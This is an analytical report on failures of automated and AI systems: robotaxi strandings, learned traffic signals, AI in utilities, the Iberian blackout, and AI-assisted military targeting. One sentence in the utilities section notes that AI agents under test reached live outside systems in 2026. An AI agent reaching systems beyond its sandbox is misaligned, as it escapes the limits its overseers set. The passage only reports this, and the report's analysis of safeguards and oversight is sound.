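The stranding on the Fourth of July 2026 was less excusable because the date was known in advance. More than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at one junction with a line of others waiting behind it. Human drivers slowly realized that the line was not moving and overtook it one car at a time, but the robotaxis stayed put. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. Waymo partly blamed unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

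The blackout fixes could not have helped much here, because the signals were working. On both evenings, a fleet with identical software was in a crowded place, and a sensible behavior, such as waiting behind a stopped car, did harm when dozens of cars did it. The mayor wrote to the state afterwards that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

Floods have shown how difficult this kind of behaviour is to fix. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026, which in practice meant a software update. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. On 18 November heavy rain reached San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car standing in a flooded crossing while traffic steered around it. This time Waymo had followed the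 storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The cars that got stuck had apparently erred on the side of stopping, whereas the earlier ones had driven into the water.

The same pattern occurred at roadworks. After several Waymo cars entered construction zones on freeways in May 2026, the company stopped freeway rides, made corrections and began restoring them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on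 freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the encounters in the construction zone had caused no injuries or collisions.

School buses are an even more ordinary case, since they stop on the same streets every weekday. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo faces investigations into repeated violations of bus-safety rules, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). Police records from Austin, Texas, describe robotaxis that failed to stop for the buses, drove into closed areas and did not recognise funeral processions, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. School bus stops are predictable, and Waymo's engineers surely had a rule for them, but they could not be sure that the software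 would recognise every case to which the rule applied.

A stoppage in China had a different cause. At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, began to halt in Wuhan. Police counted more than 100 and blamed a "system malfunction", the Associated Press reported. One passenger was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and got out. Some cars had stopped on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no reported injuries, according to Caixin Global (2026), which adds that the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. The authorities were still investigating the cause the next day (Reuters, 2026).

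If the early account is right, the Wuhan incident was a common-cause failure in the strict sense, because one fault stopped many cars at once. The cars in San Francisco did not share a fault, but they all needed help. Both cities' cars used the same fallback, which suits one car on a quiet street far better than a hundred cars at night, some of them in fast traffic.

### The crash record

Crash statistics give a much more favourable picture of Waymo. If the figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) are correct, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes that involved pedestrians.

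Waymo produced these figures itself. Outsiders can check part of them, because companies must report robotaxi crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. The human crash rate is harder to check because people don't report every minor crash, so it relies partly on estimates. But even if Waymo had overstated that rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have had 64 per cent fewer injury crashes. Injury crashes are also common enough to measure over this distance, but statistical proof about deaths would take far more driving.

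Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions. A steady record across many versions is still some evidence about how the company works, though not about its latest update.

The larger limitation is that these numbers count only crashes. The car that delayed the ambulance hit nothing, and neither did the three that drove among the construction workers, so neither incident counts against the robotaxis. The crash data support the claim that robotaxis make a street safer on an ordinary day for the people who walk and drive there, but they don't measure how much danger a fleet adds when many failures happen at once and delay help for people who may be nowhere near a robotaxi. SFMTA has asked for public data on the number, length and location of stops, which would allow others to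 measure that danger. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that it outweighs the injuries avoided, but no one outside the company can calculate whether it does.

### Traffic signals that learn

Many cities are also automating the traffic lights themselves. An ordinary signal follows a timetable, or extends a green light while a detector in the road registers cars. A learned controller uses reinforcement learning to choose the next phase, meaning the set of movements that get a green light together. Every few seconds it receives the state of the junction, such as the length of each queue and the current phase, and either keeps that phase or switches. It then receives a score, often the number of waiting cars with a minus sign in front. During training, the program keeps an estimate Q of the total future score for each action *a* in each state *s*, and corrects it after every step:

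Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the latest score, s′ is the new state, and the maximum covers the actions available there. The number γ sets how much later scores matter, and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the estimate for switching is −50. After the switch, 12 cars are waiting, so r is −12, and the best estimate from the new state is −40. With γ at 0.9, the target value is −12 + 0.9 × (−40) = −48. With α at 0.1, the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the target, from −50 to −49.8. After very many such corrections, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

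In a simulation of 59 junctions in downtown Toronto, learning traffic-signal controllers cut the average delay by 27 per cent when each worked alone and by 39 per cent when neighbouring controllers coordinated (El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad, 2013).

The best-known results from real streets come from systems that don't learn in this way. In Pittsburgh, Surtrac, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, repeatedly recalculates each junction's schedule and sends a traffic forecast to the next junction. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions, its developers reported journeys about 25 per cent shorter and 40 per cent less waiting. Google's Green Light project analyses driving data and suggests new timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023, when it covered 70 junctions, Google said early figures suggested up to 30 per cent fewer stops. Both sets of results come from the systems'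 makers and compare the new timings with whatever the city had before, so some of the improvement may come from replacing neglected timings, which an engineer could have done without AI.

A controller trained in simulation faces a bigger change when it starts running real traffic lights. Simulated drivers react on time and never double-park, and the simulator gives the exact length of every queue, while a real camera misses cars in heavy rain. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer, who trained a controller for a junction in the town of Lemgo, estimated in simulation that traffic would flow 10 to 15 per cent better, but warned before the street trial that simulated traffic does not match reality exactly. Training on the street would remove this mismatch, but it would mean trying out bad signal timings on real people.

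Faulty sensors can mislead any traffic signal controller that relies on them. A detector that is stuck on reports a car that isn't there, so an empty road keeps getting a green light. One that is stuck off can leave a side street on red indefinitely unless engineers have set a maximum wait. Engineers know how older controllers will respond to these faults and can give them a default timing. But a single false reading may give a learned controller a combination of inputs that never came up in training, which makes its response hard to predict. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) tested learned controllers in simulation against sensor failures, road incidents and surges in demand, and proposed designs to limit the damage.

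Attackers can also send false data. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined a traffic signal system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that relies on positions broadcast by cars. In their simulations, one car sending false positions could jam a whole approach to a junction. During the jam, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

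A traffic-signal controller can fail in unusual traffic even when all its sensors work. For example, a stalled robotaxi might block the road just north of a junction while 20 cars wait to go north and eight wait to go east on a clear road. A controller that counts only waiting cars would give the green light to the northbound cars, which can't move. A better rule subtracts the cars standing beyond the junction from those waiting before it. If 20 cars are also stuck beyond the junction, the north scores 20 − 20 = 0 and the east scores 8 − 0 = 8, so the eastbound cars go first. This rule works only if somebody anticipated the need for detectors beyond the junction and installed them. The controller also counts an ambulance as an ordinary car, so many cities fit emergency vehicles with transmitters that override the signal.

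Even a badly trained controller is unlikely to cause the worst outcome, green lights for two crossing streams of traffic. American signal cabinets contain a separate monitor that detects conflicting greens and switches the junction to flashing red. A mistake by the controller will therefore usually cause delay instead of a collision, though delay is what the patient near 7th Street suffered. The monitor and the controller both need electricity, so they stop in a power cut if the junction has no backup battery.

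## How likely is AI to cause failures in power and water supply?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system causing a large power or water outage, but this is only weak reassurance because the public knows little about where utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and report twice a year. One of its officials called a possible failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category", according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review. He said that utilities in his state used AI but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

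### What the software does

Most known uses of AI in power and water supply involve forecasting and inspection. American utilities use machine learning to forecast demand and weather, predict outages and coordinate small power sources, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority has used machine learning to analyse drone footage of vegetation. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams in the water industry. A person usually has a chance to notice a mistake by one of these systems before it affects the supply.

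Some AI acts directly on equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes where AI is used in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance electrical loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Further from the equipment, larger models predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, sometimes on data copied from the control network. CISA adds that manufacturers increasingly build AI into their devices, so a utility may acquire it along with new equipment.

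### From a wrong forecast to a blackout

Suppose a model forecasts that a region will need 10,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity at 7 p.m. The grid operator schedules that much generation and keeps another 1,000 MW in reserve. But the evening is hotter than any in the training data, and air conditioners raise demand to 10,800 MW.

An experienced operator might catch the error in the afternoon by comparing the forecast with a second one, or by noticing the heat. If nobody does, the grid's frequency starts to fall. Europe's generators turn in step to produce 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz), and they slow down when demand exceeds supply. Power stations held in reserve respond automatically within seconds. Their 1,000 MW covers the 800 MW shortage, so customers notice nothing.

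Now suppose a 500 MW power station breaks down as well, which leaves the region 300 MW short. Staff who have watched the reserve shrink may already have bought power from neighbouring grids or paid factories to shut down. If they haven't, the frequency keeps falling until it triggers protective relays, automatic devices that disconnect equipment or customers when a measurement crosses a set limit. In continental Europe, they start cutting off blocks of customers at about 49 Hz, so only some districts lose power. If that isn't enough, the remaining power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and everyone loses power.

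A wrong forecast therefore causes a blackout only if it coincides with other failures. If the forecast is badly wrong on one day in 100 and a large power station breaks down independently on one day in 50, both happen on the same day once in 5,000 days, or about every 14 years. But a heatwave can cause both. If the station breaks down on one in five of the days when the forecast is badly wrong, they coincide once in 500 days.

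These layers give less protection when AI controls the switches. Gartner (2026), a technology consultancy, gives the example of a model that mistakes demand for instability and disconnects entire regions. Reserves can't help, because there is plenty of power but it can't reach customers. A conventional program could block the command whenever the measured frequency is normal, or limit how much the model can disconnect at once.

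Water supply usually fails more slowly than power supply. If a faulty sensor shows that a water tower is full, the controller stops the pumps while the tower drains. A second sensor or a low-pressure alarm would reveal the error, and staff may have hours to deal with it before the taps run dry. Errors in chemical treatment leave less time to respond, since a wrong reading could send badly treated water into the pipes before anyone tests it.

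### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within about half a minute. AI had no known part in it, but the investigation shows how a modern grid can fail despite all its safeguards. About 60 million people were without power or otherwise affected, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, the trade publication Digital Substation reports. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presented its conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

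The imaginary heatwave caused a power shortage, but the problem in Spain was excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid. Operators manage voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it.

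Before the blackout, power on the grid had been oscillating. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand, which took too long. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations also did less to control the voltage than the general rules required.

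| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses of generation in the table add up to 2,010 MW, less than 8 per cent of Spain's demand at the time. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and relays disconnected more plants. The relays protected individual plants from high voltage but made the problem worse for the others. Many relays had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Small generators, such as household solar panels, also disconnected, and local grid operators couldn't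 monitor them in real time.

The frequency fell to 48 Hz, according to early data from ENTSO-E (2025), and relays began cutting off customers. This couldn't stop the collapse, because it only remedies a shortage of power. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The blackout shows that a person supervising an AI controller might have only seconds to intervene, and that a safeguard against one kind of failure can be useless against another, but it is not evidence of how often AI fails. It also shows that a grid can fail even after passing a security check. Digital Substation reports that calculations that morning had found the grid secure against the loss of any single component.

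But in Spain, people switching reactors by hand were too slow. Faster automatic voltage control might have prevented the blackout, which is an argument for more automation, though not necessarily for AI. The panel considers the solutions already technically feasible.

AI has also affected the grid through the electricity its data centres use. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a power line failed near Washington, D.C., and data centres using more than 3,000 MW switched to backup power almost simultaneously. That was about 3 per cent of demand on a grid that serves 67 million people. There was no blackout, but lights flickered across the region and the grid took more than ten minutes to settle. As in Spain, equipment that protected each site put the wider grid under strain. The cause was the amount of electricity the data centres used, and the effect would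 have been the same if their computers had been doing work unrelated to AI.

### Gartner's prediction

In February 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country". The press release gives no probability or method, though it refers clients to a longer report.

Some arithmetic shows how bold the prediction is. If "by 2028" means within two years, the 19 individual countries in the G20 provide 38 country-years in which it could come true. For an even chance that it does, the annual probability p in each country must satisfy:

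(1 − p)^38 = 0.5

p ≈ 1.8 per cent

The word "will" suggests more confidence than that, and a 90 per cent chance would require p to be about 5.9 per cent. By a rough count, three of the 19 countries have had near-total national blackouts from any cause since 2000, in Italy in 2003, Turkey in 2015 and Argentina in 2019. That is about 0.6 per cent per country per year. Gartner doesn't specify whether it means national blackouts. If it does, AI alone would have to cause them three times as often as all causes together have in the past to give the prediction an even chance. The prediction is far more plausible if closing one port or one regional grid for a day would count.

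The trade publication CybersecAsia objects that companies with products to sell can easily amplify a prediction that has no published method. It argues that weak management of ordinary software is a more immediate danger than AI, and that infrastructure failures have rarely started with AI errors alone. In 2021, for instance, the operators of America's Colonial Pipeline shut it down as a precaution after criminals attacked the company's office computers. Some of the experts the article quotes run security companies, which also have products to sell.

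It might also be hard to tell whether the prediction had come true. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster warns of "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", but either could just as easily cause conventional software to fail. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian panel started work in May 2025 and published its final report in March 2026. It found no single cause. If AI were one of several causes of a blackout, people could argue for years about whether Gartner had been right.

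A national shutdown caused mainly by AI before 2028 therefore seems unlikely. Smaller failures in which a model plays some part are much more likely, and some may already have happened unreported. Gartner's advice is useful even if its predicted date is wrong. It recommends that utilities test changes on a detailed digital copy of the system, monitor those changes in real time so that they can reverse them, and let authorised staff override the AI. An override would help against a slow fault, but probably not against one that spreads as fast as the Iberian blackout did.

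### Deciding what to leave to the machine

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. They advise utilities to first check whether an established technology would do the job. If a utility does choose AI, they recommend limiting how far it can control equipment without human involvement, setting thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation or to staff, and sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. AI agents under test reached live outside systems in 2026, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

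Human checks also have weaknesses. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, and CISA warns that false alarms can distract them and lead to more errors. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day and one is about to fail. If the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of the healthy pumps, staff will get about 20 false alarms that day and at most one real one, and they may soon stop checking the alarms.

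Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI trained on ordinary variation copes badly with a crisis. It may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The experiments on distribution shift support this argument, although the paper itself is conceptual and includes no tests of utility software. It proposes four kinds of human oversight for different tasks:

| Oversight | What people do | Suggested use |
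|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set limits in advance | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Routine operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits, and make the hard trade-offs | Large outages and other crises |

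Sharma and Pursiainen also match these forms of human oversight to sectors, mainly for robots and vehicles. A person can just watch a robot on a routine inspection of a water pipe, but should approve any action that affects safety or supply. For energy, they recommend that a person watch or approve in normal times and take command in a large outage. For hospitals, they recommend that a person approve actions by default.

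This division of work is reasonable, but it depends on switching from one kind of oversight to another in time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also judge badly under stress. In Spain, nobody could have recognised a crisis and taken command in the 24 seconds between the first loss of generation and the separation from France. For anything that fast, people have to decide beforehand what the software may disconnect and what happens when its readings make no sense.

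Many utilities lack the staff to do this well. A workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found large differences in money, data and expertise between infrastructure companies. It was often unclear who in a company was responsible for AI risk, which one participant called a "hot potato". Companies had established ways to share information about cyberattacks, but no clear equivalent for AI failures and no agreement on what counted as one. A small water company whose software misread a sensor might switch to manual control and fix the problem without warning the next town, which could be using the same product.

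## What do recent wars show about AI targeting and civilian harm?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Later evidence points to an outdated American database that still listed the school as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing the targets. The US military had used AI software to prepare the attack, and critics blamed AI for the deaths before this evidence emerged.

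Reported death tolls from the strike on the Iranian school differ. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, and attributed the figures to UN and Iranian officials. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) estimated that nearly 200 people died, about 120 of them children. A September Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

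The September report is the most detailed public account of what went wrong. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation, which was still unreleased when the report appeared. Outsiders therefore can't check the account against documents, and the officials may have had reasons to stress some failures more than others.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and used social media.

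In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, government auditors reported long-standing faults in the system. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But commercial images from about 2019, when that image would have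 been taken, already showed a playground, so the image may have contained more clues than the report suggests.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg.

They used the Maven Smart System, a program by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff rank targets and choose weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began by applying image recognition to drone video. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The school's site was entered into Maven under its old classification, along with many other sites, and the program included it among the recommended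 targets for the first day.

People then reviewed the target, a process that usually involves analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high throughout. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence. One former senior official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it.

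A civilian-harm team might have looked at the site differently. Such teams map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) dates the programme's launch to 2022 and its end to 2025. Bloomberg's sources say Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command, which ran the war, had its team cut from ten people to one.

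No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but they meant American operations in general.

### Whose mistake was it?

One explanation is that human error caused the school strike and AI might have prevented it. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Iranian business listings mentioned the school, so an internet search might have prevented the strike, and software can search far more sources than an analyst can. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the school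 in Minab was at a fixed site already on a target list. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly just flown to the coordinates they were given.

The other explanation is that haste and trust in the software weakened the review. Officials from the Pentagon investigation agree that the record was wrong, but say that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

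These explanations are compatible. According to Palantir, the software worked as designed, and the staff misunderstood what it was designed to do. Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents describes this situation, in which no part fails but someone acts on a mistaken understanding of the system. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. If so, software might have caught the mistake at Minab, but nobody had set it up to do so before the war.

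Speed probably mattered, though it's hard to say how much. If, for illustration, 20 analysts had worked 12 hours a day for three days on 1,000 targets, they would have had about 43 minutes per target, which is long enough to find a school's website. But an analyst who thinks the computer has already checked for outdated information has little reason to look, and is even less likely to look when short of time.

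Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, puts much of the blame on older habits. He told the Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder reports, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also warned Albergotti that the military could become too dependent on machines and cut human review short.

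People inside the system knew that target records went out of date, so a command planning to strike 1,000 targets in a day should have expected a few records to be wrong and allowed for more checking. Nobody could have predicted from these weaknesses, however, that missiles would hit this particular school.

### Five checks on one record

Since several people had already reviewed the target, adding more reviewers may not have helped. It depends on where they get their information. Suppose that five people check each target and that each misses 10 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss an error is:

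0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Only 1 error in 100,000 gets through. Now suppose that they all rely on the same database. An entry that misled the first reviewer will probably mislead the second as well. If *c* is the chance that each later reviewer misses an error that everyone before has missed, the chance that it gets past all five is:

0.1 × c⁴

| Chance that each later reviewer repeats the mistake | Errors that get past all five |
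|---|---|
| 10 per cent (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 160 |
| 90 per cent | about 1 in 15 |
| 99 per cent | about 1 in 10 |

In the last row, the five reviewers miss 9.6 per cent of errors, hardly better than one reviewer alone. A sixth who reads the same record would reduce that to 9.5 per cent. A sixth who consults a different source, such as a current map, would reduce it to 4.8 per cent, even if they missed half of all errors. It would take 69 more reviewers reading the same record to reach that figure.

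The percentages are invented because nobody has published Central Command's real miss rates, but the structure resembles the reported one. A lawyer who reads that a site is a naval base will consider whether a naval base is a lawful target. An image specialist who expects a base may mistake a playground for a parade ground. The wrong record is a common-cause failure because it affects every reviewer.

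Software that compares each target with public information adds a separate source, whereas software that reads only the official database adds another check that depends on that database. Some targeting experts have proposed comparing targets with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. If such a program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 sites to check by hand, which seems worth the effort. The program would still miss a school that opened last month and was not yet on the map.

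### How well does the software recognise targets?

Image recognition apparently played no part in choosing the school, but the military uses it for other strikes, and its published accuracy is poor. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats. The software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

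The earliest models did worse. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in a book on the programme that their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. An experimental Air Force system tested in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the test said the system had been trained on the wrong data, a case of distribution shift. An officer told to accept any answer with confidence above 80 per cent would have accepted mostly wrong ones.

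All these figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe the models that American forces used in Iran. The figures also combine missed targets with false ones. Analysts who check what the software flags can reject a bus labelled as a tank, but they will not see the tanks it missed. The comparison between 60 and 84 per cent therefore does not show how well people and software perform together.

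Civilians may die even when the software detects something correctly. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, cites Manson's book for the account that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, one of the men in the vehicle, told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of his friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

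If Barakat's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then had to decide during a raid who was inside it. Without the software, perhaps nobody would have noticed the vehicle. Better detection gives commanders more objects to judge, which can lead to more deaths if their judgement does not improve.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's image recognition reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars had been tracking reported American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before with the two years after in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a version of his article for The Intercept. The figures below come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). I calculated the deaths per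 strike from the summary's totals.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19.

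The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rate rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

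The counts are uncertain. In 2020 Airwars estimated that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The minimum in the newer analysis is 104 for just four of those years. Airwars has presumably documented more incidents since, possibly more for one period than for the other.

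The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven caused deaths in Somalia, but it counts against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, since Shabibi found no evidence that harm had fallen. Looser rules could also have hidden a real improvement. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but didn't give data that would show whether it does protect them.

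### Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly measured the error rate of an AI targeting system called Lavender and accepted it. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

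The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. On this view, officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence their commanders had chosen to accept.

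That would shift responsibility from a hurried officer to the commander who set the threshold, but the errors would remain. If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. With a sample of 400, sampling error would put the number between about 2,600 and 4,800. The officers who checked the sample presumably also relied on Israeli intelligence, which could be mistaken.

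Nobody outside the military can tell how many of those people it attacked, or how many names later checks removed. But if the officers' account is right, commanders could have expected, before the first strike, that there would be thousands of errors.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Both groups had working instruments in front of them. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event about 40 per cent of the time, while those without a computer missed about 3 per cent of the same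 events.

Until recently, there was little experimental evidence on soldiers. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants used the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of some aircraft hidden.

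In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

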